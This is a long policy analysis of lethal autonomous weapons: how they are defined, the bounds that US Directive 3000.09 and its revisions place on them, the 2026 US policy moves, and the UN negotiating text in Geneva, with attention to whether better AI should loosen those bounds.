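# Policy on lethal autonomous weapons: the bounds set on them, and whether better AI should move those bounds

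## Autonomous weapons and what it means to set bounds on them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it knows what kind of thing it will attack, and roughly where and when, but not which particular object. Directive 3000.09, the United States military's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines the category in much the same way. So does *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and some weapons with 1970s electronics meet both.

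Most policy on autonomous weapons lets a machine pick its own targets, but only within stated limits. The purpose of those limits, and whether better AI is a reason to move them, depend a good deal on what the weapons do, so that comes first.

### A gun on a ship and a drone over a wide area

Every autonomous weapon attacks when its sensor readings match a target profile, the set of sensor features that it treats as signs of a target. The sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radio emissions.

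The best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm Gatling gun on warships. It shoots at anti-ship missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), it went into production in 1978 and into service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. The U.S. Navy says that the gun by itself searches for threats, detects, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has killed the target. Nobody has time to approve each burst, because the threat is seconds from impact and calls for a response faster than human reaction, according to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025).

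A loitering munition resembles a drone with a warhead. It circles over an area and dives onto a target it finds there. With some, a person chooses the target, but the Israeli Harpy attacks without human confirmation. Before launch, its crew programs in a search area and a library of radar signatures from known hostile air-defence systems. The Harpy flies to the area, orbits, and compares each radar emission it detects with the library. When it finds a match, it dives into the emitter. If the radar goes silent before impact, the weapon aborts the attack.

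*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. The Harpy has a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM flies at most 90 km at more than 1,200 km/h, so it has only about four and a half minutes in the air, too little time to search for a target. A HARM is therefore useful only if the pilot fires it at a particular radar they already know about, whereas a crew can launch a Harpy without knowing whether there is a radar in the area.

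That makes the HARM a semi-autonomous weapon, one that attacks only targets or target groups a person has already chosen. Its seeker can be just as sophisticated as a loitering munition's, but the two weapons differ in how long they can search and over how large an area. Sari similarly argues that a homing missile starts to become an autonomous weapon if its crew widens the conditions of release until it may strike any member of a class within a search zone. Limits on time and area therefore restrain autonomous weapons and, if tight enough, keep a weapon from being autonomous at all.

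Vehicles are harder for a munition to identify than radars. The Harpy recognises its target by its hostile radar emission, which is also what makes it a target. Software that looks for artillery pieces in a camera image has to rely on learned visual features, which may be poor proxies for "enemy artillery piece". Sari examines such a case using a hypothetical version of the SPICE-250, a guided munition with automatic target recognition. In ordinary use, an operator assigns each SPICE-250 its target. In Sari's version, the weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, classifies what it detects, ranks the candidates and selects a target.

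An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop before it does unacceptable damage. The Phalanx is operator-supervised, but the Harpy is not. Scharre and Horowitz concede that crews of supervised systems may be too slow to prevent the first wrong shot. They add that crews can prevent the next ones and, because they are next to the machine, can shut it down by hand. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people but does not itself apply force. An example is the American Project Maven, which detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. At least one human decision comes between such software's output and a strike, although Sari notes that with some software this decision may be reduced to a confirmation.

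People disagree about which weapons belong in these categories. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Sari excludes them because a mine waits for something to set it off and makes no comparisons, and Directive 3000.09 also excludes them. In 2018 the United Kingdom went further and suggested that even the Phalanx only detects targets using parameters its controller has set, and does not select them by its own reasoning. These disagreements matter because a weapon that falls outside the definition is also exempt from whatever limits come with it.

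### Decades of narrow use

Weapons with some autonomy in attack date back at least to the Second World War, when the German *Zaunkönig* torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two hydrophones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. It was semi-autonomous because the submarine crew had picked the ship. By 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 states that had operator-supervised defensive systems in use or in development. Militaries used these systems narrowly, to protect occupied bases and vehicles from missiles, rockets and aircraft, with an operator present.

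One exception was a loitering anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which the United States had in the 1980s and dropped in the 1990s. Another was a Russian and Chinese sea mine that releases a torpedo at passing ships. A South Korean sentry gun, which targets people, may have been a third, but reports conflicted on whether it could fire without a person's authorisation. Scharre and Horowitz found only one autonomous loitering munition in operation anywhere, the Harpy.

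More than a decade later, the ICRC still describes typical practice in similar terms. The targets are missiles, radars and warships, civilians are mostly absent or kept out by barriers, many systems are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them. It also sees practice changing, with more mobile and offensive weapons, swarms, and AI in targeting. The most cited case is Libya in March 2020, where a United Nations panel reported that Turkish Kargu-2 munitions were used against retreating forces and said they had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari is cautious about how much that account establishes. Even taken at face value, it does not show that the munitions carried out every step of finding, vetting and approving targets on board.

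Scharre and Horowitz argue that if a rule covers weapons that have been widely used for decades without significant concerns, it has probably missed what is new. That is reasonable, but the record they rely on comes almost entirely from machines that shoot at other machines in places with few civilians. The record is useful for judging weapons used against missiles over open water, but it provides very little evidence about weapons used against trucks on a road.

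### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its duties come up often in discussions of these weapons.

*Distinction* means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Some objects are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. Others, such as a hotel housing troops or a civilian vehicle carrying soldiers to the front, qualify only while they are used that way. People can change status within seconds, because a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection from attack.

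*Proportionality* rules out an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to make this judgement before the strike, and both the harm and the advantage vary with its time and place.

*Precautions* are the feasible steps that an attacker must take before and during an attack. They include doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. Taking precautions is a duty of conduct, so an attacker who took every practicable step and still made a mistake has not breached it.

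These questions are mostly easy for the crew of a ship with a Phalanx. An incoming anti-ship missile is military by nature, there are usually few civilians around, and little can change in the seconds between detection and firing. The Harpy is a harder case. Its target, a hostile air-defence radar, is also military by nature, so distinction is fairly easy. But the crew doesn't know which radar the weapon will find, so it can't say whether that radar stands in an empty field or next to a block of flats. Distinction itself becomes difficult when the targets are vehicles. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which might just as well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

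The ICRC concludes from this that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that *every* strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. Nobody can do that for an open-ended mission, so the user has to limit the possible outcomes in advance. Sari disputes part of this, arguing that nobody can fully meet the duty to verify a target until the system has found the actual object. On either view, less can go wrong if the weapon is active in a smaller area and for a shorter time.

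### Bounds, bans and existing law

We can call policies that follow this logic the defined-bounds approach. They allow a machine to select and attack targets on its own, but only after testing and approval, and only within limits on what it attacks, over what area, for how long, how many times and under what supervision. The name is not an official term, and the policies it covers differ a good deal in strictness.

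The Phalanx and the Harpy show why one limit is rarely enough. The Phalanx has a narrow set of targets, covers a small space around the ship and has a crew standing by, but it can fire repeatedly. A single Harpy can attack only once, but it can roam a wide area for hours with nobody watching. A rule that only required supervision would rule out the Harpy and allow the Phalanx, while a rule that only capped the number of attacks would do the opposite.

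Directive 3000.09 is one of the more permissive policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that it does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The directive requires tests to show that the weapons complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what commanders intend, or else break off or consult an operator. It also requires a senior-level review for the systems it covers. The ICRC wants a treaty with much tighter limits. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people directly. It would allow the rest to attack only objectives that are military by nature, in situations without civilians, under effective supervision and within limits on duration, area and scale. An ICRC working paper of August 2026 again pressed for the ban on targeting people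 and the restriction to objectives that are military by nature.

States have been negotiating limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A Group of Governmental Experts there adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report is not a treaty, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In November, states agreed to open a path towards an agreement, as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) emphasised that they did not agree on a mandate for a treaty.

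A complete ban would prohibit weapons because they are autonomous. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban before the weapons are widely used, citing operational risk, accountability, and doubts about distinction and proportionality. There is a precedent in blinding laser weapons, which states banned before armies had them in any number. But a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would include the Phalanx, which defends ships against attacks too fast for people to counter themselves. The drafters would need either a definition that excludes such systems or an exception for them, and an exception with conditions would itself be a bound on autonomous weapons.

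The other extreme is to rely on existing law alone. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that in 2021 the options before the Group of Governmental Experts ranged from a binding instrument to a political declaration to no further legal measures. The argument for adding nothing is that the three duties already cover any weapon, and that extra limits could forbid attacks that would have been lawful and even safer for civilians. The United States argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less collateral damage. Existing law is roughly like a duty to drive carefully, and a bound is like a speed limit. The duty applies on every road but leaves the judgement to the driver. The limit is cruder and sometimes stops a good driver from going at a safe speed, but it still works when the driver is overconfident.

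### What a limit rests on

Whether better AI should change a limit on autonomous weapons depends on why the limit exists. A speed limit set because brakes are poor should rise when brakes improve, but better brakes matter less if the limit is there because children play in the street. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), broadly groups the reasons for limiting these weapons into concerns about law and technology, about ethics and human dignity, and about arms races, proliferation and stability between states. Better AI affects each of these differently.

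A limit on autonomous weapons may rest on how poorly the machines perform. If a commander may not use a munition against trucks because its software confuses army trucks with civilian ones, then software that can tell them apart weakens the case for the rule, provided it was tested in conditions like those of the war. According to UNIDIR, if performance under the law is the only concern, no existing legal barrier remains once the technology demonstrably meets the legal standard, as long as it continues to do so.

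A limit may instead express a principle about killing, for example that nobody should hand an object the decision to take a human life. Making a weapon more accurate does not address that objection. Some people hold a rival principle, also recorded by UNIDIR, that there is a moral responsibility to build and use autonomous weapons if they would reduce civilian harm. Accuracy matters very much to them, so part of the disagreement is over whether performance is the right test.

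UNIDIR also worries about effects between states, including arms races, a lower threshold for using force, and a "flash war" in which each side shortens the time between decision and action until the people in charge can't keep up with events. Fewer malfunctions might mean fewer accidental clashes. But rivals are keener to match a faster and more capable weapon, and governments may trust it with more sensitive tasks, so on these grounds better AI could be an argument for tighter limits.

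Real limits tend to combine these reasons, which causes most of the difficulty. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons rests partly on a claim that sensors may not distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. If a future system could tell them apart more reliably than an exhausted infantryman, that part of the case would no longer hold. The ICRC's insistence that humans must judge whether an attack is lawful would still stand, and so would the worry that many states, and eventually armed groups, could buy the same system cheaply.

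## United States policy: Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The United States was the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The Department of Defense issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. Because the directive is an internal order, the department can rewrite it without going to Congress, and it did so in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the last version with a public text. Human Rights Watch has criticised both the 2012 and 2023 versions.

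Directive 3000.09 covers armed systems, lethal or not, from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, and munitions that are unguided or that an operator steers by hand. Every weapon it covers has to meet a general standard, and some also need approval from senior officials.

### Human judgment, time and area

Under the general standard, a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", an omission that Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) calls deliberate. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level depends on the weapon's function, the environment in which it operates, the time available and the ways it might fail.

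People can exercise this judgment before the weapon fires. A captain who switches on an automatic gun because missiles are coming in over an empty sea has made a judgment about the use of force, even though the gun then selects its own targets. If a munition searches for an hour, the commander has to exercise most of the judgment before launch, by choosing the target type, area and time.

The directive therefore requires a weapon to finish each engagement, meaning each use of force against a target, within the intended time and area, or to break off or consult its operator. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the military cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

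He is right, but the bound is looser than it sounds, because the directive sets no maximum number of hours, square kilometres or attacks. If a commander intends a munition to search a whole province for a day, it complies with the rule as long as it stays inside the province and stops after a day. The rule guards against weapons that do something their users did not intend. It does little to limit what users may intend, and the directive relies on the law of war and the officials who approve the weapon to do that.

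### Who approves a weapon

Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval twice. The first approval comes before formal development, which begins roughly when a project stops maturing its technology and starts engineering a product. Three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The second approval comes before fielding, when troops get the weapon for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must agree again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Experiments and early prototypes need neither approval, but a prototype that goes to troops for real operations counts as fielded.

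Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are supposed to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them, if they attack only objects and the incoming attack is very fast or very large
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only by attacking objects
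- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary procurement, testing and legal review. The 2023 text also requires the department to document why a weapon is exempt, ideally both before formal development and before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to the procurement form, because staff can no longer push a weapon through without asking whether it needs the directive's review.

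The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons matters a lot. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Under the 2023 glossary, a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not count as such a group. A weapon sent against five tanks that a scout has just seen is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it were sent against any tank of that model in the valley.

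Just Security describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks.

The category also depends on how people plan to use the weapon. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and could apparently carry out a whole mission alone. According to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. An army could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon just by using it differently. The directive addresses this by requiring commanders to get specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions.

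### Two imagined weapons

Suppose a gun on a hill two kilometres outside an airbase's fence protects the base from attack drones, using radar data from the base. Once it is on, it selects its own targets among the incoming drones, so it is an autonomous weapon. The second exemption applies because an operator inside the base watches a screen and can stop the gun, the gun shoots only at objects, and it defends a place full of people against drones that may arrive by the dozen. The programme's staff write down why the exemption applies, lawyers review the gun, testers try it against realistic attacks, and the base gets it without a senior review.

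If the base commander later wanted the gun to fire at the people launching the drones, the exemption would no longer apply, and the gun would first need senior approval.

A hypothetical loitering munition looks for mobile rocket launchers. Before launch, its crew marks out a 20-by-20-kilometre box and sets a two-hour limit. The munition searches the box with a camera, recognises launchers with trained software, and dives onto one without human approval. It isn't semi-autonomous, because "rocket launchers" are a general class and no operator chose the particular launcher it attacks. None of the exemptions applies, because nobody supervises the munition and it isn't defending anything.

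Before formal development begins, the three officials must verify seven things. The design must allow for appropriate human judgment, and the munition must be able to stay within its assigned area and two-hour limit. The design and planned use must account for risks to non-targets, such as civilian lorries that look like launchers. They also check the safeguards against failure and tampering, the plans for testing, the plans for following the department's ethical principles on AI, and a preliminary legal review.

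When the munition is ready for troops, officials look for results instead of plans. Testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers must have finished their full review. Operators need training and an interface they understand, and someone must monitor for changes in the environment or the data that could make the munition fail. Once in use, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions when it reaches the edge of its permitted area or the end of its two hours, and it must stop if the enemy is jamming its radio.

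The approval covers the munition as the officials reviewed it. Adding supply trucks to the targets, or searching a city instead of open country, requires both approvals again if the change is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval. So does a substantially different algorithm. Better AI therefore does not automatically count in a weapon's favor under the directive. A more accurate recognition model may help persuade the reviewers, but installing it may also require another review. That is sensible when a weapon's software changes every few years, but could become a heavy burden if it changes every few months.

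In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers. A waiver lifts only the senior review and its checklist. The standard of human judgment, the testing requirements and the military services' separate duty to carry out legal reviews still apply. The U.S. Congress' draft *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of such waivers.

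### What changed after 2012

The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the 2023 version partly to rules that require the department to reissue directives periodically and partly to a decade of change in the department and the world. The revision kept the directive's basic structure and its most important sentence, on appropriate levels of human judgment. Scharre considers that sentence's unchanged wording significant because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it.

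The 2023 revision reworded the rule on targeting people but did not change its substance. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior approval, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text limits the exemption to "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment. Neither version bans autonomous weapons that attack people. A sentry gun that fires at anyone who approaches a fence would need senior approval, even with an operator watching, but it could be approved. This limit is much weaker than the prohibition the ICRC wants. It also does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack people without senior approval because an operator has chosen the targets.

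Several changes in the revision made the directive stricter. The 2012 text limited engagements only in time, while the revision also limits their area. It adds a check on risks to non-targets, a definition of a specific target group, and a list of modifications that require a new review. A new working group advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and supports the officials who conduct the reviews.

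Other changes loosened the directive. In Scharre's reading, the 2012 exemption covered only supervised weapons placed next to the people they protected, so that someone could walk over and shut down a malfunctioning gun. Under that rule, the imagined airbase gun two kilometres outside the fence would have needed a senior review. Another new exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, even if the attack is not very fast or very large. Scharre notes that the navy could now put a supervised air-defence system on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Testing previously had to "ensure" that weapons worked as planned, but now it has to provide only "sufficient confidence", which he calls a softer requirement.

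The 2023 revision also dropped a rule about lost radio links. Under the 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles had to be designed so that they could not choose new targets if communications failed. A drone that is meant to choose its own targets when jammed needs a senior review under the 2023 text, because it has an autonomous mode. But the new exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to do, whereas the old rule required designers to prevent the behaviour, so the older wording was safer for drones used where jamming is common.

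The wording of the waiver also became broader, because the 2023 clause omits the 2012 clause's explicit exception for legal review. Another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews, so a waiver would not exempt a weapon from review. It could, however, remove the senior officials' duty to check that the review had been done.

### The critics and the defenders

Human Rights Watch objects that nobody outside the Pentagon can tell what an "appropriate" level of judgment is, or who decides. The defence is that no single level would suit every weapon, since a rule loose enough for a ship's gun would be far too loose for a munition that roams over villages. That is a good reason to keep the standard flexible but not to keep the results secret, and the secrecy is why the standard is so hard to judge.

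In 2019 a spokesperson told reporters that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Officials were still not discussing past or future reviews that autumn, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The record until 2019 might mean that the military was building nothing that needed a review, or that programmes stayed inside the exemptions to avoid one. Outsiders cannot know how strict the reviewers are, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

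Critics and defenders of the clearer procedure partly agree about its effects. A commentator told Breaking Defense that it gives project managers a "green light", because they now know which criteria they must meet. Human Rights Watch also thinks the added detail may speed up the development of autonomous weapons, but sees that as a drawback. Which side is right depends on whether the criteria are demanding enough, and the missing record of reviews would be the best evidence of that.

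Human Rights Watch is concerned that a waiver can remove even the senior review required for a weapon designed to attack people. The testing and legal requirements that remain partly address this concern, but they leave much of the checking to the military service that wants the weapon. Human Rights Watch asks the department to limit its use of waivers. That limit would be easier to verify if the department published each waiver and gave it an expiry date.

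Some of the complaints about wording are less convincing. Human Rights Watch regrets that the 2023 version drops several uses of the word "control", which covers both the physical ability to act and the mental act of judging. An official replied that the word had caused confusion about how control differs from judgment. The 2012 passage that Human Rights Watch quotes was about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties, and the 2023 text still requires protection against interference by such parties. The new definition of "unintended engagement" still includes unacceptable collateral damage, although Human Rights Watch fears that it covers force against the wrong target but not unintended harm to others.

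A more serious problem is that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the police, the border authorities or the CIA, which has used armed drones. Its defenders can fairly answer that a department can only give orders to itself. Human Rights Watch recommends a national law or policy, so on this point it is criticising the government for not having one.

### The rewrite due in September 2026

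On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews after that, because the abilities of AI systems change quickly. Department rules had allowed a directive to stand for up to ten years. The order followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

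The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive should change. It sets a general policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing, systems that people can monitor and correct, and commanders who remain accountable. An official could cite it to support either dropping a layer of approval or adding a test. It applies more widely than the directive, since intelligence agencies must bring their own policies into line with it, but it contains no rules on when a weapon may select targets.

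The deadline fell on 3 September 2026. No public text of a revised directive, and no report that the Pentagon had issued one, could be found by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so even a published directive might not contain the whole policy. Both earlier versions were public. Keeping this one secret would be a loss, because the directive's text is most of what outsiders know about how the United States limits these weapons.

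A week after the order, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would reduce those risks if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened testing or gave commanders less room for judgment. His concerns were largely military. According to his office, he asked about autonomous weapons killing American troops by mistake, and about enemies provoking incidents so that allies stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace. He also asked what protects civilians in the countries that host those forces. The department had until 26 June to reply.

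Outside analysts mostly wanted clearer definitions. Just Security argues that the directive needs an update, starting with cases like the scattered tanks, but not an overhaul. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the yearly reviews but recommends that the definition of an autonomous weapon include software that selects targets for other weapons.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for its first operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command still needs legislation from Congress.

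### The Senate's draft law

Congress may put some of the limits into law, which would prevent the department from changing them on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft included a section on autonomous weapons that the Republican majority accepted from a largely Democratic proposal. The bill was still a committee draft that summer, and its later progress was unconfirmed as of early December.

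The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly had a provision with that aim added to the bill, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The new phrase alone would be no clearer than the old one, but the committee also spelled out what it requires, according to the Arms Control Association. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if something fails. They must get enough data to monitor it, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the existing review process into law, and a separate provision would keep AI out of any decision to launch a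 nuclear weapon.

The part on supervision could change policy the most. Under the directive, supervision helps a defensive weapon qualify for an exemption, but an unsupervised weapon can still get approval. If the law required supervision of every autonomous weapon and a means of stopping it, the imagined loitering munition would need a working radio link for its whole flight, or a design that aborts when the link fails. That would remove much of the reason for building it. The committee does not seem to want the department to give up such weapons in general, since the same draft urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The effect would therefore depend largely on how the final text defined supervision.

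The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The directive already requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, but a shared record would let reviewers learn from other programmes' mistakes, including those that hurt nobody. It would also give officials better evidence than a manufacturer's promises when they decide whether improved software justifies a wider limit. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds, even though the draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions.

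## The text negotiated in Geneva and the positions of states

The Pentagon can change Directive 3000.09 on its own authority, but the rules under discussion in Geneva require the agreement of 128 states, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

### How the Convention makes rules

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework treaty from 1980. Most of its rules are in protocols on particular kinds of arms, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A treaty on autonomous weapons under the Convention would probably be another protocol.

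The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. It can also get a sentence removed from a report by refusing to accept the report otherwise. This tends to produce weak texts, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons have at least accepted any text that passes.

The parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, after several years of informal meetings, according to Digital Watch. In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Elements are draft provisions, and this wording left open whether they would end up in a treaty or a non-binding document.

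The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings in three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a session in which he described the process to diplomats preparing for the November conference. On the last evening, 4 September 2026, he proposed stopping the clock so that the group could finish on time. According to Human Rights Watch, the group finished in the early hours of 5 September.

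Except for the definition of the weapons, the wording quoted below comes from a December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), not the adopted report. Later statements by the chair and delegations show many, but not all, of the changes made after that draft.

### Which weapons the text covers

The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its operator. Sari quotes and criticises this wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

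The word "capable" helps determine which weapons the text covers. Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record that the test is what a system can do, not the purpose or primary function its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on purpose and function but had not adopted them, according to a United Nations transcript. Anduril's Altius drone, which could apparently carry out a whole mission alone, would therefore probably count even if an operator approved every attack. A test based on capability makes it hard for an army to escape the rules by promising to use a weapon in a certain way. It also covers many weapons, which gives states a reason to resist strict rules for all of them.

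The text makes an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon picks the individual objects, the text still covers the weapon.

Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction, so the Geneva text also leaves unresolved the case of drones sent against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. How such a case is classified matters more under the Geneva text, where it determines whether any of the provisions apply, than under the directive, where it determines whether the weapon needs a senior review. The exception also fits awkwardly with the rest of the definition, because it depends on how people use a weapon on a given occasion, while the rest depends on what the weapon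 can do.

Sari mainly objects to the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated" combination, which limited the system to parts the weapon needs to work. A weather station may help a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the system. The chair said that the new phrase means the same and avoids a term that delegations interpreted in different ways. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. In a network where one sensor spots a target, another confirms it and any of several launchers fires, the parts that make up the "weapon system" may change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need the legal review that many states must carry out for new weapons.

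### What the text prohibits

The December draft restated prohibitions that already apply to all weapons. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law, and it prohibited using them to attack civilians.

Another provision dealt more directly with the problems that autonomy raises. It prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. A commander who could not foresee what a searching munition might strike in a particular town would have been barred from using it there, even if it had worked well in the desert. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this prohibition essential. The ICRC wanted to keep both the prohibition and a requirement in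 the July 2026 draft that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

Neither survived in that form. Brazil complained that the final version did not recognise the prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit, and the ICRC's delegate listed a ban on unpredictable systems among the losses. Human Rights Watch reports that the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were dropped from the text. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had said two days before the group finished that some delegations did not see these as agreed terms of humanitarian law.

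The chair says the adopted report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is a weaker standard than reliability and predictability, because a user can understand that a weapon is unreliable. Engineers can also measure and improve reliability and predictability. Because the text no longer includes those words, it gives states little basis for arguing about how reliable a weapon must be before it may search a larger area.

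The December draft also had a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a small exception for training and countermeasures. The chair removed it on 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that buyers pass such weapons on to others. Human Rights Watch says that the text also lost references to design and development, and one to ethical considerations.

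### Human judgement and the limits on use

The December draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of the weapons within the law. Delegations disagreed about when people have to exercise it. In 2025 the chair asked them whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and attacks targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists his questions.

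The adopted report seems to accept both. Italy's delegate said it recognises human judgement and control exercised "directly or indirectly". A crew that marks out the Harpy's search area and loads its library of radar signatures would then be exercising control, even though nobody watches the weapon afterwards.

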